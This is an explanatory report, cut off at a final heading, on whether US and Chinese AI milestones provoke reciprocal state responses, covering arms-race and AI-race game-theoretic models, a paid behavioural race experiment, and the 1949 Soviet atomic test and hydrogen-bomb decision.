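# Do US and Chinese AI Advances Speed Each Other Up? Rival Milestones, State Responses and the Prospect of a Lasting Monopoly

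## What would count as one state reacting to the other's advance

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments regard the technology as a source of wealth and military strength. Since about 2017, politicians, executives and journalists, especially American ones, have called the relationship a race. Part of this idea is that when a laboratory in one country shows a markedly better system, the other state responds with more money, looser rules and faster construction, so the two countries push each other to move faster. Many people add that the winner could then keep the most powerful AI to itself.

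Timing alone can't show that one country's advance caused the other's response. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on reasoning problems. One day later, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out a plan by the American company behind ChatGPT and its partners to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure in the United States. R1 can't have prompted the plan, which was already under way. According to TechRepublic's *Stargate's First AI Data Center in Texas*, builders started work on the first site in June 2024, seven months before R1's release, and S&P Global (2025) noted that the plan included projects the companies had already announced.

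### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *capability milestone* is a publicly visible advance by one laboratory that changes what others believe AI systems can do or who leads. The advance must be visible because governments can't respond to a system they don't know about. It must also change beliefs, because a record test score that everyone expected gives governments no new reason to act.

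*Compute* is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Export controls* are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related services to another country. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese firms still get access to some of them. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes smuggling prosecutions and reports American lawmakers' claims that Chinese firms rent the restricted chips in third countries.

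An advance can spread through open-weight models and distillation. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. R1 was one example. A developer has no practical way to take the parameters back once it has published them. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce part of its ability. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but distilling another company's model without permission is disputed. The Straits Times reports that the US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", and that Beijing calls the accusations unfounded.

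A state can respond to a rival's milestone through several *policy levers*: investment, regulation, energy and data-centre construction, restrictions on the rival, and talks. An *action-reaction dynamic* exists when one state's advance causes the other to do more than it otherwise would have done. The extreme case is a *Sputnik moment*, named after the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, in which a rival's achievement shocks a state into a large mobilisation. Opening talks or tightening safety rules in response also counts as a reaction, though it doesn't speed up AI development.

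### Who acts

Headline writers credit "America" or "China" with responses made by companies. The first funders of Stargate, an AI infrastructure venture, were the Japanese investor SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. President Trump announced the venture with their executives beside him, but the money was private, as Bisnow's *OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle Launch $500B JV For AI Infrastructure Investment* shows. The government influences such a project through permits, land, power supply and rules, so those are the places to look for a response by the state.

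In the United States, the White House issues executive orders, the Commerce Department runs export controls, the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers, Congress passes laws and sets budgets, and the Pentagon buys military technology. In China, the State Council (the cabinet) publishes national plans, the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, and the Communist Party leadership sets the direction both follow. Laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also work under that direction, but they don't speak for the state.

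Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. But China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article also reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI programme would probably need. A Chinese founder's ambitious statements in an interview are therefore weak evidence of what the government intends.

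### Competing, reacting and arming

People who talk about an AI race often conflate three claims. One is that the US and China are competing, which few people dispute. China set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Trump declared in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Competition between two states doesn't by itself establish that each one's advance makes the other do more. Both may invest heavily in AI because each expects to benefit from it, much as countries once electrified without a rival provoking them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) asks whether a competition is "genuinely reciprocal or just parallel modernization".

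The remaining claim, and the narrowest, is that the competition is an arms race in the military sense. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) takes its definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term for states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not because of unrelated domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

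Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, says that AI fails this test because it is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and takes up little of the military budget. By one estimate, AI research made up about $5 billion of the Pentagon's budget of over $700 billion in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent. Counting private investment would raise the total, but most of that money doesn't go into weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition" over which military can put the technology to use.

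This argument has a gap, because Wallace's test concerns growth and Scharre's figure is a share. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year before inflation. On its own, that growth rate would pass, but Wallace meant total military outlays, and $1.8 billion is about a quarter of one per cent of a budget the size of 2020's. The request is also smaller than the 2020 estimate, so the two figures clearly cover different things. Scharre's conclusion still holds for the budgets he examined, but it depends on the size of the sums, which can grow. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, lists growth in AI with both civilian and military uses among the pressures now reshaping the competition.

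Scharre prefers the term *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe, and they respond in kind. The term doesn't require spending to reach any threshold. He worries that armies will adopt automation faster than they can control it, or skip testing, because they believe a rival is about to automate first.

Others object that the label does harm whether or not it fits. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that race talk could encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction, told almost exclusively in the West, and said that the real race to AGI is between mostly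 American companies. Rendall and colleagues add that the two states don't yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd if it is in a race. These sources are not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of this point.

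Some writers defend the "arms race" label in a qualified form. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted an AI arms race, but one made up of many races, with a blurred line between civilian and military uses, and probably not a US–China duel. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a forum of scholars, likewise replaces the single race with overlapping competitions in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. Stefka Schmid and colleagues propose "innovation race" as a middle ground. Their research group, PEASEC, says in its summary that states mix economic and security interests with a wish for status. Even critics of the label accept part of the case for it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real shifts, such as China's national goals, and Scharre told TIME that a lack of coordination could still lead to a dangerous arms race.

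The most important reply is that a false belief can have real effects. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not racing now but may feel compelled to if the American story becomes widely accepted. Transformer's account of a 2025 conference in Shanghai offers a small sign of this. The White House had just declared a race for global dominance in the opening line of its AI plan, and a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it describes a reaction, even though no army had bought anything. The causal claim can therefore be true where the military one is false, and it has to be judged on its own evidence.

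### Five questions for each case

To tell a reaction from a coincidence, one has to ask the same things of every milestone:

1. What became visible, and when?
2. What then changed on each policy lever?
3. Had the state or the companies already planned the change?
4. Did the people who decided name the rival?
5. What else explains the change?

A test for reactions has to include the policy levers a government left unchanged, or else any new programme will look like a reaction. It also has to separate promises from money spent. Whether a measure was already planned matters a lot, because data centres, power plants and budgets take months or years to prepare, whereas a president can sign an order in an afternoon. A rival's milestone may still enlarge or speed up a programme that was already planned, in which case only the added size or speed counts as the reaction.

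A government's mention of its rival is good evidence that it was reacting to that rival if the mention accompanies the decision, but poor evidence if it comes afterwards. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, on the day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, later said that R1 showed the president "was right to rescind" it. Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact, so his remark does not show that R1 motivated it.

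States also react to advances they expect, so anyone who looks only for responses that follow a famous model will miss some. The Biden administration imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before R1. A year earlier, a national commission on AI had warned about China's "plans, resources and progress" and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

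As for what else might explain a change, four rival explanations come up again and again.

A country's AI investment and policy can change for reasons other than a rival's advance. The simplest is commercial competition at home. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would be buying chips to beat one another even if China had no AI industry. In China, earlier industrial policy is another reason. The AI+ Initiative follows the pattern of the 2015 Internet+ plan, and the goal of leading by 2030 predates the AI systems most people have heard of. A change of government can also alter regulation abruptly for partisan and ideological reasons, as when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

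Lobbying is hard to separate from a reaction to a rival's advance. Transformer documents how regularly American companies invoke China when they want something. OpenAI's submission on the White House's AI plan mentions the country more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was already telling the Senate that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win. But an argument that companies have made for years cannot by itself explain why a rule changed in a particular month. A rival's milestone may finally make the argument persuasive, in which case the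 advance took effect through lobbying and both explanations are true.

### Holding a capability alone, and staying ahead

Much of the urgency comes from the thought that the leader might gain a *lasting monopoly*, meaning that one state alone has a given level of AI capability for long enough to shape the balance of power, despite rivals' efforts to match it. This is different from staying ahead, though the two are easy to confuse.

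Suppose China reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the United States. As long as this pattern holds, the United States is always ahead, but its monopoly on any particular capability lasts only six months. The delay is the *capability gap*, which is how far one country's best models trail the other's. Analysts measure it in months or in benchmark points, and points don't convert neatly into time.

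Whether a six-month lead is "lasting" depends on what the capability does. Six months could be ample for breaking into a rival's computer networks, but far too short for rebuilding an economy around new machines. Export controls may lengthen the gap, while distillation, open-weight releases and espionage shorten it. The greatest uncertainty is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that gives an advantage to whoever starts first, a gap of months could widen until the follower can no longer catch up in any useful time.

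Advocates of racing rely on different sides of this distinction. According to Transformer, some officials around Biden believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, which is a claim about one fixed threshold. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could spend part of it on safety. That argument requires only a lead of some months, not a monopoly. Abiri objects that capabilities spread so fast that any advantage is gone within months. This objection is strongest against the hope of a monopoly. It weakens Aschenbrenner's point about safety only if the gap itself is closing, because a follower that always matches the best model a year late ends each monopoly but never takes the lead.

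## What race models and a behavioural experiment predict

The five questions help to tell a reaction from a coincidence, but they don't indicate how large a reaction to expect or when it should be strongest. Formal models of races predict both. Their builders make assumptions about what each rival wants, knows and can change, then work out what the rivals would do. The models' predictions differ on some points that matter here, such as whether a state that has fallen far behind tries harder or gives up.

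### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair of equations that most later work on arms races builds on. Two countries have arms levels x and y, which change over time like this:

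dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms level rises. k is how strongly the country responds to its rival's level, and a is how much the cost of its own arms slows its build-up, an effect Richardson called fatigue. g covers whatever would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. l, b and h are the corresponding terms for the second country.

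The variables x and y can represent the effort each state puts into AI as well as weapons. The constant then represents reasons for investing that are unrelated to the rival, such as commercial demand or an older industrial policy.

Suppose both countries have a constant of 10 and a cost coefficient of 1. Their levels stop changing when each equals 10 plus k times the other, that is, when both equal 10/(1 − k).

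| Sensitivity to the rival (k) | Level at which each country settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 1 | None; both levels keep rising |

A rise in sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies each country's effort by two and a half, because when one country increases its effort, the other responds, which leads the first to increase its effort again.

The example also shows that a capability milestone could have a temporary or a lasting effect. If both countries start at 20 with a sensitivity of 0.5, and one jumps to 30 with no other change, the rival climbs to about 22 and then both drift back to 20. If news of the milestone instead raises both countries' sensitivity to 0.8, they climb to 50 and stay there. If only one country's sensitivity rises to 0.8, that country settles at 30 and the other at 25.

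In these terms, a true Sputnik moment would be a lasting rise in a state's sensitivity to its rival's advances. One large announcement wouldn't establish this, because a more sensitive state would also respond more strongly to later advances.

Real data are seldom so easy to interpret. Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But Smith points out that the same growth could come from processes inside each country, without either reacting to the other, or from both sides responding to a third party. The numerical example has the same problem. If one country's constant rises from 10 to 15 for purely domestic reasons, its total settles at about 27 and its rival's rises in response to about 23. Both totals rise, although no advance by the rival started the process.

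Some governments have followed a rule of this kind. Before 1914, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. But the model has done poorly as a general law. Smith reports that most surveys of the research, including one he co-wrote, find limited evidence of stable equations linking rivals' military spending or capability. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down around the time both became nuclear powers.

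Smith also cites the objection that Richardson's model implicitly assumes constant or declining returns to extra effort. With increasing returns, there may be several levels at which the rivals could settle, and the leader's dominance can reinforce itself. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, could produce increasing returns, and the table above would then no longer apply.

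Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". More recent models of AI races instead assume that each competitor works out what the others will do and chooses its best reply.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

The best-known of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The report appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

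Each team has a *capability*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it ends in a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

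*Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety follows a simple rule:

winner's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

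With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the winner's safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, so the second team would cut its precautions and win. When the leader chooses 0.5, overtaking and losing are both worth 0.2 to the second team, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

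The rule implies that a large lead increases safety, as Aschenbrenner argued, but that enmity reduces this benefit. With the same lead, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent at an enmity of 1, but the leader takes full precautions if enmity is 0.3 or less.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a way to lower enmity. Competitors promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. If the winner gives away half, and the teams consider a donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls from 0.6 to 0.375, and the leader's safety in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The proposal is for companies, and it depends on everyone believing that the winner will pay.

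Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing about how it compares with its rival expects to win half the time. Cutting safety a little would improve those odds slightly, but it would also add danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, so with these numbers the cut isn't worth making. When teams can compare themselves, some find that they are nearly level, and a small cut can then decide the race. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when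 enmity is low and capability matters little.

A capability milestone gives a government useful but incomplete information about how close its rival is. Officials can test a model that a foreign laboratory has released, but not the one it is still training. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises a 2024 article on international technology races by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as a study of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, partial knowledge creates most of the risk that full knowledge would, so a state can have a reason to cut corners on safety without knowing exactly how close its rival is.

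In the 2013 model, all competitors choose once, at the same time, and can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Governments can also build power stations, buy chips or restrict their rivals, which would change the capabilities that the model treats as fixed. The model's prediction therefore concerns regulation. It predicts that pressure to loosen safety rules will grow when a milestone shows that the race is close.

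### When a follower gives up

In Richardson's equations, a country does more whenever its rival does more, however wide the gap between them. Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s concluded instead that a wide gap can reduce effort on both sides. A firm far behind in a contest with one prize has little chance of winning, so further spending gains it almost nothing, and it may drop out. Fudenberg and Koh trace this discouragement of laggards to models in which firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. When the laggard gives up, the leader can reduce its effort too. This *discouragement effect* implies that rivals try hardest when they are close.

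For the United States and China, the direction of the surprise would then matter as much as its size. A milestone that shows the follower is closer than anyone thought, as R1 did, should make both sides try harder. One that shows the leader is further ahead could make the follower either try harder or give up, depending on how hopeless its position looks.

A state may be less likely than a firm to give up when it falls behind. A patent race has a single prize, whereas a country that comes second in AI can still use the technology in its factories and its army. Distillation and open-weight models also make catching up cheaper than leading, so a distant follower's spending isn't wasted. Giving up is most plausible where second place is worth very little, as people who expect a lasting monopoly believe it is. If Chinese leaders shared that belief and thought the American lead was out of reach,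 the model would predict that they would race less or turn to other options, such as talks.

### Seeing the rival's progress late

In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, from September 2026, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they think the results might also apply to the US and China.

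Two firms that are level can *race*, advancing at full speed indefinitely, or *pace*, advancing only as fast as safety improves. Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year and pacing by 10 per cent. Under the model's formula, both firms do better by pacing only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. Even then, each firm has to trust the other to hold back.

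The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead would do better to pause and let the danger fall until its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Rendall and colleagues' worry about the American story of a race fits this middle range well, because a government that becomes convinced its rival is racing may start to race, even though both would have held back under different expectations.

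The authors then assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the result. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead.

The two models seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether information increases risk because they let competitors use it differently. In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how close they are and then make a single choice, so they can use the knowledge only to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. For states, the practical difference is between continuously seeing what a laboratory is doing and hearing about a finished model. States get only the news from a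 milestone, and they get it late. A government that knows this may well react to progress it only suspects.

### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the effect of rivalry. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories in one country each decide what share of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. Gan compares them with laboratories that gain nothing by arriving early, and with laboratories under a rule that sets the same share for all.

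| Situation | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

Racing laboratories move faster than the common rule would allow because they compete for commercial leadership and because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everybody. Removing the competition first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already counts the full danger of its own work, removing the competition closes only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. The average across the two orders is about 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

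The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then sets the incentive to win at the strength that makes them choose that share. This partly builds in a large role for the contest. The exercise does show that if laboratories go that fast despite so much danger, their speed can't be explained by impatience and indifference to shared risk alone.

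The model includes no foreign rival, yet competition among domestic companies is enough to make them rush. The speed of American laboratories is therefore no evidence that they are responding to China.

A Chinese laboratory that caught up might still act as one more contestant. In Gan's baseline, two laboratories take about 28 months, three take 18, and four take less than 15. The model fits this case only loosely, because American and Chinese companies have different customers, chips and governments. Gan covers verified restraint between countries in a companion paper. Within one country, he finds that if a single laboratory slows to the pace a common rule would set, risk falls by only 27 per cent as much as it would if the rule bound everyone.

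### An experiment with paid participants

All of these results follow from assumptions about how competitors choose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed the choices of 338.

Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step, and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 points each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each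 round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent cap faced a 30 per cent risk.

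The experiment's caps come close to testing an earlier model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) derived three risk zones for a short race with these speeds, and one of the caps falls in each zone. Below a risk of about 33 per cent, players choose haste, which is also best for the group. Above about 78 per cent, they choose caution, and that is again best for the group. Between those values, players drift into haste even though the group would do better with caution.

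Even under the highest cap, 90 per cent, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would also tie, but could expect only about 7 points each. Yet a player whose opponent always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything.

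Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main expectations before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected more Safe choices under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under both. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10 per cent cap after behaviour had departed from their original model, and participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time under it.

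The results that gave the paper its title come from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers hadn't committed to in advance, of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. In their fullest model, a rival's Unsafe move was followed by more Unsafe play, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). This multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance rises to roughly 65 per cent.

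Being ahead had a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of lead (p = 0.048), which would lower the same player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 43 per cent. That figure applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, because the model contains *interaction terms*, which let the effect of one thing depend on another. If the player had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the model adds 0.466, and the effect of a lead becomes +0.170. If both had chosen Unsafe, it is +0.205. On these estimates, a lead makes a player less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both chose Safe but, if anything, more likely to choose it again after having just done so.

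The finding about position is also fragile, because it loses statistical significance (p = 0.113) if the model leaves out what the player did in the first round. The regression treats each step of lead or lag alike, so it can't test the patent-race prediction that a follower tries harder when slightly behind and gives up when far behind.

The evidence for a response to the rival's last move is stronger, but the effect shrinks in the preregistered type of model, where the coefficient is 0.282 and the p-value of 0.057 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The authors also warn that their estimates don't isolate cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything both players did earlier. Most of the variation from one round to the next remains unexplained.

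Taken at face value, the experiment shows that participants responded more reliably to the rival's latest action than to its position in the race, a distinction the theoretical models do not clearly draw. A capability milestone mainly reveals a rival's position. If states behaved like these participants, news that a rival had loosened its safety rules might provoke a stronger response than news of its latest model.

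States may behave very differently from the experiment's participants, who were individuals, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, playing for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. They could see their opponent's every move, exact position and accumulated risk, which no intelligence service can provide. Each participant chose alone within two minutes, whereas a government's response has to go through ministries, budgeting and often a legislature, where people with other aims can block or redirect it.

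The dangers also differ, because a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, while a serious AI accident could harm both countries and everyone else. Every participant had a rival, and the experiment didn't vary the strength of the competition. Without a group that developed the technology alone, it can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from Unsafe paying better in every round.

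## The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and Sputnik in 1957

People who expect a rival's AI milestone to set off a national mobilisation often have in mind the Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, and its launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. American military spending nearly quadrupled within two years of the atomic test, but the Korean War triggered the largest increase. The United States founded a space agency a year after Sputnik. Some of what followed the two Soviet milestones had begun before them.

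### Forecasting the end of the monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. American intelligence analysts had expected it to last longer. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks that their forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise. In 1946 the analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest date and mid-1953 the most likely, and they repeated this forecast five days before the test.

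The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and on how long the American project had taken. They also assumed that Western export restrictions were leaving Soviet plants short of equipment.

In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for shipment to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted the geological figures instead and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

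### Why it lasted four years

A shortage of rich uranium ore probably slowed the Soviet bomb programme. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet engineers often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 per cent. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

Other advantages shortened the delay. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. German specialists under Nikolaus Riehl produced uranium metal at a plant near Moscow. The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists. *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* (Ojserkis, 2014) cites the physicists' later claim that they had two designs ready in 1949, a copy of the American bomb and one of their own, and tested the copy. They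 tested a bomb of their own design in 1951, which suggests that espionage saved them only a year or two.

The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known for certain when they began their project. After Hiroshima everyone knew, and the US government published an official technical history within days, so export restrictions could no longer contain this knowledge.

### What the United States could do with it

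The nuclear monopoly let the United States demobilise quickly after the war and rely on atomic bombing, which was cheaper than keeping a large army in Europe. The monopoly may also have deterred a Soviet attack there, but historians can't tell without knowing what Stalin would otherwise have done.

The American atomic monopoly gave Washington little power to make the Soviet Union change course. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and President Truman responded with an airlift. The bomb didn't save the Nationalist government in China either.

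The United States' four-year monopoly on atomic bombs was long enough to affect how it defended itself, but it didn't let Washington dictate terms. This was partly because the arsenal was small, with about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. The bombs were also hard to use. Ojserkis notes that Western Europeans feared they would fall on their own territory as Soviet troops advanced across it.

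### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union kept its test secret, but American aircraft picked up the radioactivity, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September 1949. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) adds that the Soviets were evidently shocked, because they did not know the Americans could detect a test.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then reviewed its whole programme and turned its attention to the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which scientists had been discussing for years. In November its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). The commissioners expected the weapon to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, gave it a better than even chance of working, and thought it would take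 at least three years to develop. They said the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time.

The commissioners disagreed about how to respond. Lilienthal and two colleagues advised Truman not to develop the hydrogen bomb for the time being. Lilienthal argued that the existing bombs were a sufficient deterrent and that the new one would add little. The other two commissioners wanted to approach Moscow in secret about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, warned that renouncing it would hand the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly".

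On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Paul Nitze, then the State Department's head of policy planning, writes in *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994) that the debate had come down to whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and that Truman authorised a faster programme once he heard that it could. Nitze adds that Soviet work on the weapon had begun three months earlier, unknown to Washington.

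This is a fairly clear reaction to a rival's milestone. The idea was older than the Soviet test, but the test prompted the review, and officials named the Soviet Union while they were deciding. They were reacting partly to a Soviet programme that they only suspected existed.

The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But the Soviet device used a more limited design, and the Soviets didn't test a true equivalent until November 1955. The second American monopoly lasted either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

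People still disagree about whether Truman was right to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American in 1975, the physicist Herbert York concluded that the scientific advisers who had opposed the weapon were "basically correct".

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

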